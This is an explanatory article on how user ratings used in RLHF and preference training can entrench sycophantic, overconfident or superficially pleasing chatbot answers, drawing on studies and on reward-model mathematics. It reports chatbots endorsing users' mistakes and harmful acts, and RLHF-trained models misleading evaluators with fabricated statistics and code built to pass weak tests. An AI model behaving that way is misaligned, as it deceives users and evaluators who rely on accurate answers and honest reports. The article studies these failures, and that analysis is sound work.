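# Whether user feedback used to improve chatbots can entrench the answers users prefer

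## How do users' ratings come to change what a chatbot says?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next words and picking one. Its makers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions well. Some of the judgments about what counts as a good answer come from user feedback, which people give when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers on the screen, or write "no, that's wrong" in their next message.

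People can like an answer because it agrees with them or sounds very confident, rather than because it is right. If companies train chatbots on users' approval, they may entrench such answers. "Entrench" can refer to three different outcomes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Entrenchment can mean that a chatbot gives an answer more often after a round of training than before. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more prone to sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong or unwise. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days after it had finished rolling it out, so the increase in sycophantic answers did not last in that form.

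Entrenchment can also mean that an answer persists when a company replaces its model, as companies often do. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more with each generation. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That reward was not a tally of users' votes, so the case shows only that a rewarded habit can persist in later models.

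Finally, an answer can resist correction, meaning that it persists even after someone tries to remove it. Suppose a chatbot explains an aeroplane's lift by saying that air must cross the top and bottom of the wing in equal time, which is a popular but wrong explanation. The company adds correct explanations to the training data, but users keep voting for the simpler one, and the next version of the chatbot still gives it.

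### From one click to a new model

When a user asks whether to repay a loan early and gives the reply a thumbs-up, the click only creates a record; it doesn't change the model at that moment. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer tool AI Studio, lists what the record includes: the prompts and responses, any uploaded files, the rating, any comment, and technical details such as which model wrote the answer. When a user chooses between two answers, Google also keeps the rejected one.

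The company then selects and cleans the records. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions steps to reduce personal information before training, but gives no rule for deciding which votes to trust.

Even a huge pile of votes covers only answers that people happened to see. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number predicting how well people will like the answer. The standard way to get such numbers out of choices between two answers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r, and assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

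P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the reward gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90:10 split gives ln 9, or about 2.2. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities its scores imply match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula determines only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and no score marks the point where an answer becomes good. A 60:40 split produces the same difference of 0.41 whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60 people love it and 40 can't stand it. The difference is also the same whether A wins that split by flattering users or by being correct.

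With a reward model in hand, the company can change the chatbot itself. OpenAI describes the cycle: the model writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. When the ratings come from a reward model of human preferences, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual aim is to make the average reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In symbols, training looks for the chatbot π that maximises

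E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_base )

Here x is a question, y is an answer that the new model, π, writes to it, r is the reward, and E takes the average over questions and answers. The base model, π_base, is the model before this round of preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers have moved from the base model's. It is the average of ln( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) over the answers the new model writes, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

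The penalty is there because the reward model is an estimate, and people's votes support it only for the kinds of answers they voted on. For very different answers, a high score may mean little. The penalty also stops the formula from favouring the single highest-scoring answer every time. A large β keeps the chatbot close to its base model, while a small β allows strong optimisation pressure, under which even a gap of 0.41 can come to dominate what the chatbot says.

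Developers can also use votes without a reward model, through direct preference optimisation. For each pair of answers, this method adjusts the chatbot so that the chosen answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the base model.

Training rarely rewards user approval alone. OpenAI weighs several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. In the simplest case, where the total reward is a weighted sum, an answer that gains 0.41 on approval but loses 1 on correctness scores higher overall only if approval has at least about two and a half times the weight of correctness. Votes for a pleasing but wrong answer can therefore have no effect or a large one, depending on weights that users never see.

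The company then tests the candidate model. At OpenAI, as of 2025, these tests included automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while others keep the old one. The company compares the two models on thumbs votes, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. User feedback is therefore used twice, as a reward in training and as evidence in the decision to release. Even a company that never trained on votes would select for what users like if it released whichever candidate won its A/B tests.

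Once the new model is released, it answers all users, so the next person who asks about repaying a loan may get a reply slightly more like the one the first user approved of, whether or not that reply suits their loan.

### What each kind of signal can reveal

Votes and side-by-side choices are explicit feedback, meaning that the user intends to give an opinion. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer enough to click, but not why. The borrower may have liked the arithmetic or the reassurance. Users also often click before they have acted on the advice and found out whether it was any good. Thumbs-down votes are roughly informative because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean that something went wrong.

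A user's choice between two answers to the same question is cleaner evidence than votes from unrelated conversations, because the question doesn't vary. But the choice shows only which answer the user preferred, so picking the better-sounding of two wrong answers leaves the same kind of record as picking a right answer over a wrong one.

Users who don't click a rating button may still react to an answer in their next message, and developers can collect these reactions as implicit feedback. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, searched WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for signals such as thanks, praise, complaints and requests for revision. About 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn contained any. Dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones by 27,711 to 8,186. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, sampled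 10,000 exchanges from the same collection and found that 82% of the follow-up messages expressed no opinion of the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The exact shares deserve little weight, because the two teams defined their categories differently and both left most of the sorting to a language model. Still, it seems safe to conclude that users complain more often than they praise, and most often do neither.

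When users don't react to an answer, it is hard to tell what they thought of it. When Peng and colleagues inspected a sample by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Users may move on because they are satisfied or because they have given up. Implicit feedback can catch errors that users notice, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain and also moves on, perhaps with a thank-you. A rephrased question is ambiguous too, because the first answer may have failed or may have been good enough to make the user curious.

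Complaints can be more informative than votes because users often say what was wrong. Shi and colleagues used such complaints to build preference data. They treated the answer that had annoyed the user as the rejected one, had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want, and then had a model write a preferred answer to fit the summary. The user never saw this "preferred" answer. In a check on 500 samples, more than 70% of the preferred answers written by GPT-4 fitted the users' wishes better than the alternative, compared with about half of those written by smaller models. A chatbot trained on such data therefore learns partly from a language model's interpretation of what users want.

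Users also complain about correct answers. Peng and colleagues noticed that people often react angrily when a chatbot correctly refuses a sensitive request, and they had a language model find and correct the labels of about 572 such cases, roughly 0.3% of the 186,000 or so examples in their finished dataset. Without the correction, the smaller of their two reward models favoured the refusal in only 28.5% of the test cases where refusing was right, compared with 90.4% with it. Its accuracy on harmless requests was higher without the correction, at 97.0% rather than 72.0%, as one would expect of a model that had learned to score all refusals low. A few hundred unjustified complaints were enough to reverse the model's preference, though this result comes from one small reward model, and the damage was easy to repair once somebody had looked for it.

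The same study also has evidence in favour of user feedback. On a hard benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the factual answer despite distracting differences in style and length, the larger WildReward model scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users object to long answers that are wrong. That is plausible, but a language model had first sorted and corrected the labels, so raw reactions might not do as well.

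Preference data can come from paid raters as well as from users. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A rater can follow instructions and take time to check a claim, but doesn't share the user's purpose or have a stake in the outcome. Shi and colleagues argue that raters' preferences often differ from those of real users. Raters also disagree with each other. Human annotators in that study compared pairs of answers against a checklist of one user's wishes and agreed about 63% of the time.

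### A change for everyone or a change for one user

Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its outputs, so it affects everyone who uses that model. With memory and custom instructions, the company instead stores text about one user, such as a fact from an earlier chat or a request for short answers, and feeds it to the model along with that user's next question. This doesn't change the weights or other people's answers. If someone corrects a chatbot and gets a better reply the next day, memory is a more likely cause than training.

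Memory and training also differ in how easily a user can undo their effects. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they don't want Gemini to use it to personalise answers. Users can't delete a vote's effect on a trained model in the same way, because that effect is spread over weights that millions of other examples also shaped. Memory can still make a shared model's answers even more agreeable. OpenAI has seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

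### What the companies say they do

All three companies reserve the right to train on ratings. Rating a response can also allow each company to train on the conversation, even if the user's settings would otherwise exclude it.

OpenAI trains on individuals' conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

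Anthropic has let consumers choose whether it trains on their chats since its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out a separate rule for ratings. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID, and may train on it. Anthropic may also train on the chats of commercial customers who use the buttons.

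Google may train on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Turning it off stops this unless the user sends feedback, in which case Google collects the feedback along with up to 24 hours of recent chats and keeps what its reviewers have read for up to three years.

These permissions don't show what actually went into a given model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, names the thumbs buttons as a route by which chats may enter training, and separately lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists user chats and "human-preference data" for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Neither summary states whether the preferences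 came from users or from paid raters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes ChatGPT and Codex conversations among the possible sources but does not mention ratings.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, grades these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports average grades of mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Even a summary with top marks would not show how strongly users' votes influence a model. The official template covers where data came from, but it has no field for the number of votes, the rules for discarding them, the weight of approval against correctness, or the size of β. None of the three companies discloses this information in its summary or its policies on user data. The clearest public confirmation that thumbs votes were used as a reward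 in training a released chatbot is still OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, which the company wrote because the update had gone wrong.

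## Do people rate pleasing and confident answers above correct ones?

Training on users' votes can entrench a wrong answer only if people, or a reward model that imitates them, score it above a right one. Experiments since 2023 show that this sometimes happens. When people choose between an answer that agrees with someone else's mistake and one that explains it, they usually choose the explanation. They judge less accurately when they can't check the answer, when it sounds confident, and when it concerns their own behaviour.

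### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices, using a formula much like Bradley and Terry's but with a weighted sum of the features in place of the reward gap.

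The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points (a reward gap of about 0.24). Answers that GPT-4 judged truthful were also more likely to win, so the crowdworkers rewarded both agreement and truth. This analysis doesn't directly test which one wins when they conflict.

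To find out, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained the error, and a sycophantic answer. To make the sycophantic answer as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. This suggests a strong reward tilt, meaning a higher average reward for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it. The tilt mostly disappeared when the correction included an explanation. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, though the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time among the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated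 most likely to be true.

Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test favored corrections in that the crowdworkers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves and had no pride at stake. But it also used more persuasive sycophantic answers than most chatbots produce, because each was the best of 4,096 candidates.

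Using such a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they sampled, the less the chosen answers deferred to a user's suggested answer or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, the chatbot repeated users' mistakes about poems more often and gave more praise to arguments that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so reinforcement learning can't have been its only source.

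Even where selection reduced sycophancy, it left more than necessary. Sharma and colleagues found that the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when a request for truthful answers was placed before each conversation. They also took the hardest misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers to each from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and kept the highest-scoring answer. About 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with the roughly 25% that would have remained if a perfect scorer had always put truth first. So in about half of these cases a truthful answer was available but not selected, though it may have been a weak answer because it came from a model told to be sycophantic.

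People who ask a chatbot about their own quarrels have a personal stake in the answer, unlike crowdworkers judging whether a stranger is wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) examines how people rate the advice they get about their own quarrels.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the writers' actions in 51% of cases.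 When given descriptions of harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

How much sycophancy these figures imply depends on which human judgments the models are compared with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to the journal, Shaoshuai Meng raised methodological questions. Cheng and colleagues conceded in their reply that any single human baseline is imperfect, because users treat a chatbot sometimes as an adviser and sometimes as an assistant. Their result held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead of Reddit users'. It is still not known whether a user's friends would be as indulgent as the models.

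The experiments on ratings don't depend on that baseline. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had blamed that person and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised them.

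In every experiment, participants rated the affirming replies higher in quality, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 9–15%. They trusted the affirming chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. The affirming replies also strengthened their belief that they were in the right, by one to two points, and reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Neither the reply's tone, warm or neutral, nor telling participants that a human had written it significantly changed these judgments.

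Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings resemble thumbs votes more than side-by-side choices. This may matter because someone who saw both kinds might have noticed that the affirming replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. The experiments had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. The ratings from the real conflicts show that people like a chatbot to take their side, but nobody established who was right in those conflicts. The imagined conflicts came with an outside verdict, so they are better evidence that people like this even when they are wrong.

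### Confidence

People can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves and excluded outright refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%.

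Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in them. Cautious answers also got the lowest quality scores. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this alone doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, since a good answer may also seem confident.

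In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators more for judging correctly, which gave them a reason to care about facts that people rating "quality" may not have. The researchers used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on earlier human judgments of such arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, which is roughly how their evaluators checked code.

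The evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a question and ten to check each program, and did not know whether the model had been trained with RLHF. They approved more answers from the RLHF-trained model, although the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
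|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, which imitated human approval, and not reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about seven billion parameters, and current ones would get many of these questions right, so the percentages won't apply to them. But evaluators could still be misled in the same way on any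 task where a model makes mistakes they can't spot in time.

Reward models can also score an answer higher because it expresses confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a line stating a confidence level out of 10, so that two copies of the same answer differed only in that number. The reward models consistently scored the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the copy with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. Preference data rarely contain such numbers, so the reward models may have learned this bias from something similar, such as confident wording.

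Leng and colleagues studied how preference training affects calibration, the match between how sure a model sounds, or says it is, and how often it is right. They compared two pairs of models before and after this training. On common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave varied confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

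The researchers conclude that standard RLHF worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. On maths, science and common-sense questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, RLHF lowered Llama's calibration error in five of six comparisons. It raised Mistral's in five of six, mostly by less than half a percentage point.

A model's calibration error can fall even as its stated confidence rises. On maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 54.8% before RLHF to 73.9% after it, while its calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers used to calculate the error, the error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, adding accuracy and error gives Llama an average stated confidence of about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after it.

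Leng and colleagues also tested two repairs. One retrained the reward model to give good answers a higher score when they stated high confidence, and bad answers a higher score when they stated low confidence. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores:

r = r̂ + 2 (r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if it is 10%. The gain and loss are swapped for an answer one point below average. On common-sense questions that Llama answered directly, the retrained reward model cut calibration error from 17.3 to 12.1 points and the formula cut it to 4.6, with no loss of accuracy.

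This is encouraging, but both fixes use human preference to judge whether an answer is good. So if raters like a wrong answer, the formula rewards the chatbot for sounding sure of it.

Overconfidence has persisted since then, although recent studies can't establish how much of it comes from preference training. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that only 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, meaning wording that signals doubt. Hedges were less common in right answers (11.1%), so they provided some information, but 40.2% of the answers without one were wrong. When questions left out what or whom they were about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers first mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) likewise found that most models hedge poorly by default, but that explicit instructions or further training improve their hedging.

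*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what an AI partner told them. When the researchers hedged only the statements they knew to be wrong, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct statements, which had no hedges, hardly changed. In another version, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty and appeared on 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points for wrong statements and 18.4 points for correct ones, though neither drop was statistically significant.

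So people can make good use of doubt when a chatbot expresses it in the right place. But a well-placed hedge works by making people less willing to accept an answer. If they also rate that answer lower, training on their ratings will remove the hedge where it was useful. The experiment doesn't show whether they would rate it lower, because a user may reject an answer and still give it a thumbs-up for honesty. Hosking and colleagues found that cautious answers got low scores, which suggests that many users would not do this.

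### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

People can favour an answer for features that have little to do with whether it is true or agrees with the user. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness, along with flattery. Because these features often occur together, they made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of them. For example, they had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate its jargon, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. Because both answers in the pair were rewrites, side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one over the other.

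For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. These verdicts conflicted with the scores of four open reward models in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness the conflict exceeded 50%, and the reward models favoured the exaggerated answers much more often than people did. A vague answer might be that exercise "supports health" and "enhances well-being", with no explanation of how. Conflict was lowest for lists, at 12.6%. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

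People and reward models chose the flattering answer at similar overall rates but disagreed in 40.6% of cases, so they often chose it for different questions. Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This is a concern for anyone who uses a language model to stand in for raters or to interpret users' reactions, as Shi and colleagues and Peng and colleagues did in their work on implicit feedback.

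The researchers traced part of the problem to the preference data behind all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These moderate preferences may reflect other qualities of the answers, but a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the feature itself. Across the constructed pairs, the reward models tended to choose answers with the five features, while people on balance slightly disfavored them (average correlations of +0.36 and −0.12, respectively).

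To fix this, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to exaggerate one of the features, and trained the reward models to keep scoring them below the chosen answers. Conflict with human judgments fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, mostly through improvements on vagueness and jargon, while scores on a general benchmark stayed about the same. But conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured flattery more than people did before the training, so training them to mark it down made them favour it too little.

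That failure suggests a limit of the whole approach. Developers can correct a reward model that exaggerates people's tastes by comparing it with people, but if people themselves like flattery, a reward model that matches them better will reward flattery too. The study covers only single questions in English, and because the four reward models learned from the same data, its results may reflect that dataset more than reward models in general.

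### Why raters get it wrong

Raters often can't check an answer. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other least about factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and most about refusals, at 0.94. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, and RLHF can make them harder still to find. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including fabricated statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators came up with. Models can learn to do this without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns approval.

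More time and better tools should help with errors of this kind, but they help less if the rater shares the user's mistake. Someone who learned the false equal-time explanation of a wing's lift at school has no reason to check it, and may mark down the correct explanation because it is more confusing. A myth that many people repeat can fool both raters and models, which could explain why Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers became less reliable on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more plausible.

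Raters also judge by how an answer feels. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the question. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge the details. If so, a pleasant first impression could lead raters to miss errors.

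Flattery can be hard to recognise. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to a Stanford account of the research (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called the behaviour unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Users who take such a reply for impartial analysis have no reason to discount it.

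Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could change which answers paid raters prefer. Someone who spends the day reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Their evidence for the strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers screen violent and abusive material. They have no direct evidence that it affects preference data, but they propose a way to audit for it.

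Their argument does show why collecting more ratings may not help. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the chance across all ratings rises by f × δ, however many ratings the company collects. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53:47, which gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of about 0.12. Errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset only when they point in different directions, so more ratings would also not correct for a misconception that most raters believe or a confident tone that most of them trust.

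Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that people who work for the same contractor on similar material may also make the same mistakes. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Their ratings then provide only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. A company that treated all 1,000 as independent would be far too sure of its results. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

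According to the audit, the hypothesis predicts that raters will favour validating answers more the longer they have been exposed to distressing material. It also predicts that chatbots trained on their choices will be unusually quick to validate users and slow to redirect them when prompts concern distress or loneliness, but will behave normally on neutral questions. Outsiders can test the prediction about chatbots, but only companies and their contractors have the records needed to test the one about raters. If raters' preferences stay stable over time, once the auditors account for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis becomes much less convincing.

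### Where ratings are reliable

Ratings are still informative. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, people who couldn't look anything up still usually preferred corrections with explanations to flattering answers that a reward model had picked from thousands of attempts. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to the wrong question, crowdworkers rated them lower than the genuine answers more than 97% of the time.

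Hosking and colleagues also checked ten kinds of error and found that six lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered them much less. The other four, including harmful content and bad grammar, each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the study can't show whether raters would have penalised them.

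A low rating therefore often marks a real fault, particularly one that is easy to see. A high rating is weaker evidence that an answer is good, because the rater may have missed an error that took effort to find. Low ratings of refusals are less reliable, since Peng and colleagues found that users also complain about justified refusals.

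## How does training turn a slight preference into a dominant answer?

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer one answer to another, and the base model gives the two equally often. After training on those votes, the model may give the preferred answer 60% or 98% of the time. The result depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how far training pushes the model from its base towards high-scoring answers.

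In the RLHF objective, a smaller penalty β allows stronger pressure, so it is convenient to measure the pressure as k = 1/β. (Some papers use the letter β for the pressure itself.) The objective then has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(k · r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies the probability of each answer y under the base model by a weight, e^(k·r), that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, r. Dividing by Z, the average weight of the base model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

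The exponential comes from the penalty. Imagine shifting a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. For each unit shifted, the average reward changes by r_A − r_B, while the penalty changes by β times the difference between ln( π(A) / π_base(A) ) and ln( π(B) / π_base(B) ). At the optimum these two changes cancel out, and rearranging gives

π(A) / π(B) = ( π_base(A) / π_base(B) ) · e^(k(r_A − r_B))

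So training multiplies the base model's odds by a factor that depends on the reward gap. In Bradley and Terry's formula, e^(r_A − r_B) is the odds that people choose A, which are 1.5 for a 60:40 split. For that split, the factor is 1.5 to the power k, which is 1.5 when k is 1, about 7.6 when k is 5, and about 58 when k is 10.

| How often the base model gives the preferred answer | After training, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
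|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The votes are 60:40 in every cell of this table, so the preference is equally strong in every column. A pressure of 10 is not extreme. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a β of 0.1, which makes k 10, for the preference training of two open models, Zephyr and Tulu 3. Both used direct preference optimisation, which has the same ideal solution. But real training can stop well short of that solution, and Zephyr's went through its preference data only once.

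Because k multiplies the reward, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling k. If a company adds users' votes to other rewards, giving the votes more weight also widens the gap between answers users like and those they don't, even when β stays the same.

### When training makes a chatbot more agreeable

The same formula can show when training will make a chatbot more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. They give each possible answer a label g, which is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of g is then the model's chance of endorsing the mistake, and training changes it by

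Cov( g, e^(k·r) ) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to carry more weight than correcting ones. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreement goes together with high weight among answers that the base model already gives. Since g is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base model's chance of agreeing, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of correcting answers. In the 60:40 example with k = 5, the weights are about 7.6 and 1, and their average, Z, is 4.3. The change is 0.25 × 6.6 / 4.3, or 0.38, which takes the chance of agreeing from 50% to 88%, as in the table.

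The factor p(1 − p) explains why a confident model barely shifts. It is largest when the base model endorses the mistake half the time and close to zero when it almost never does. If the model endorses a mistake in one answer out of 1,000, the same votes and pressure raise that only to about eight in 1,000. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This is right for moderate pressure, but the bottom row of the table shows that strong pressure can raise an answer's frequency from 1% to 37%. A model is safe only if the wrong answer starts out so rare that it remains rare after training multiplies its odds.

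When the training pressure k is small, e^(k·r) is close to 1 + k·r, and the share p of agreeing answers changes by roughly k · p(1 − p) · d, where d is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Sycophancy then rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. As pressure grows, the few highest-scoring answers gain more weight, and the average rewards can stop predicting whether sycophancy will rise or fall.

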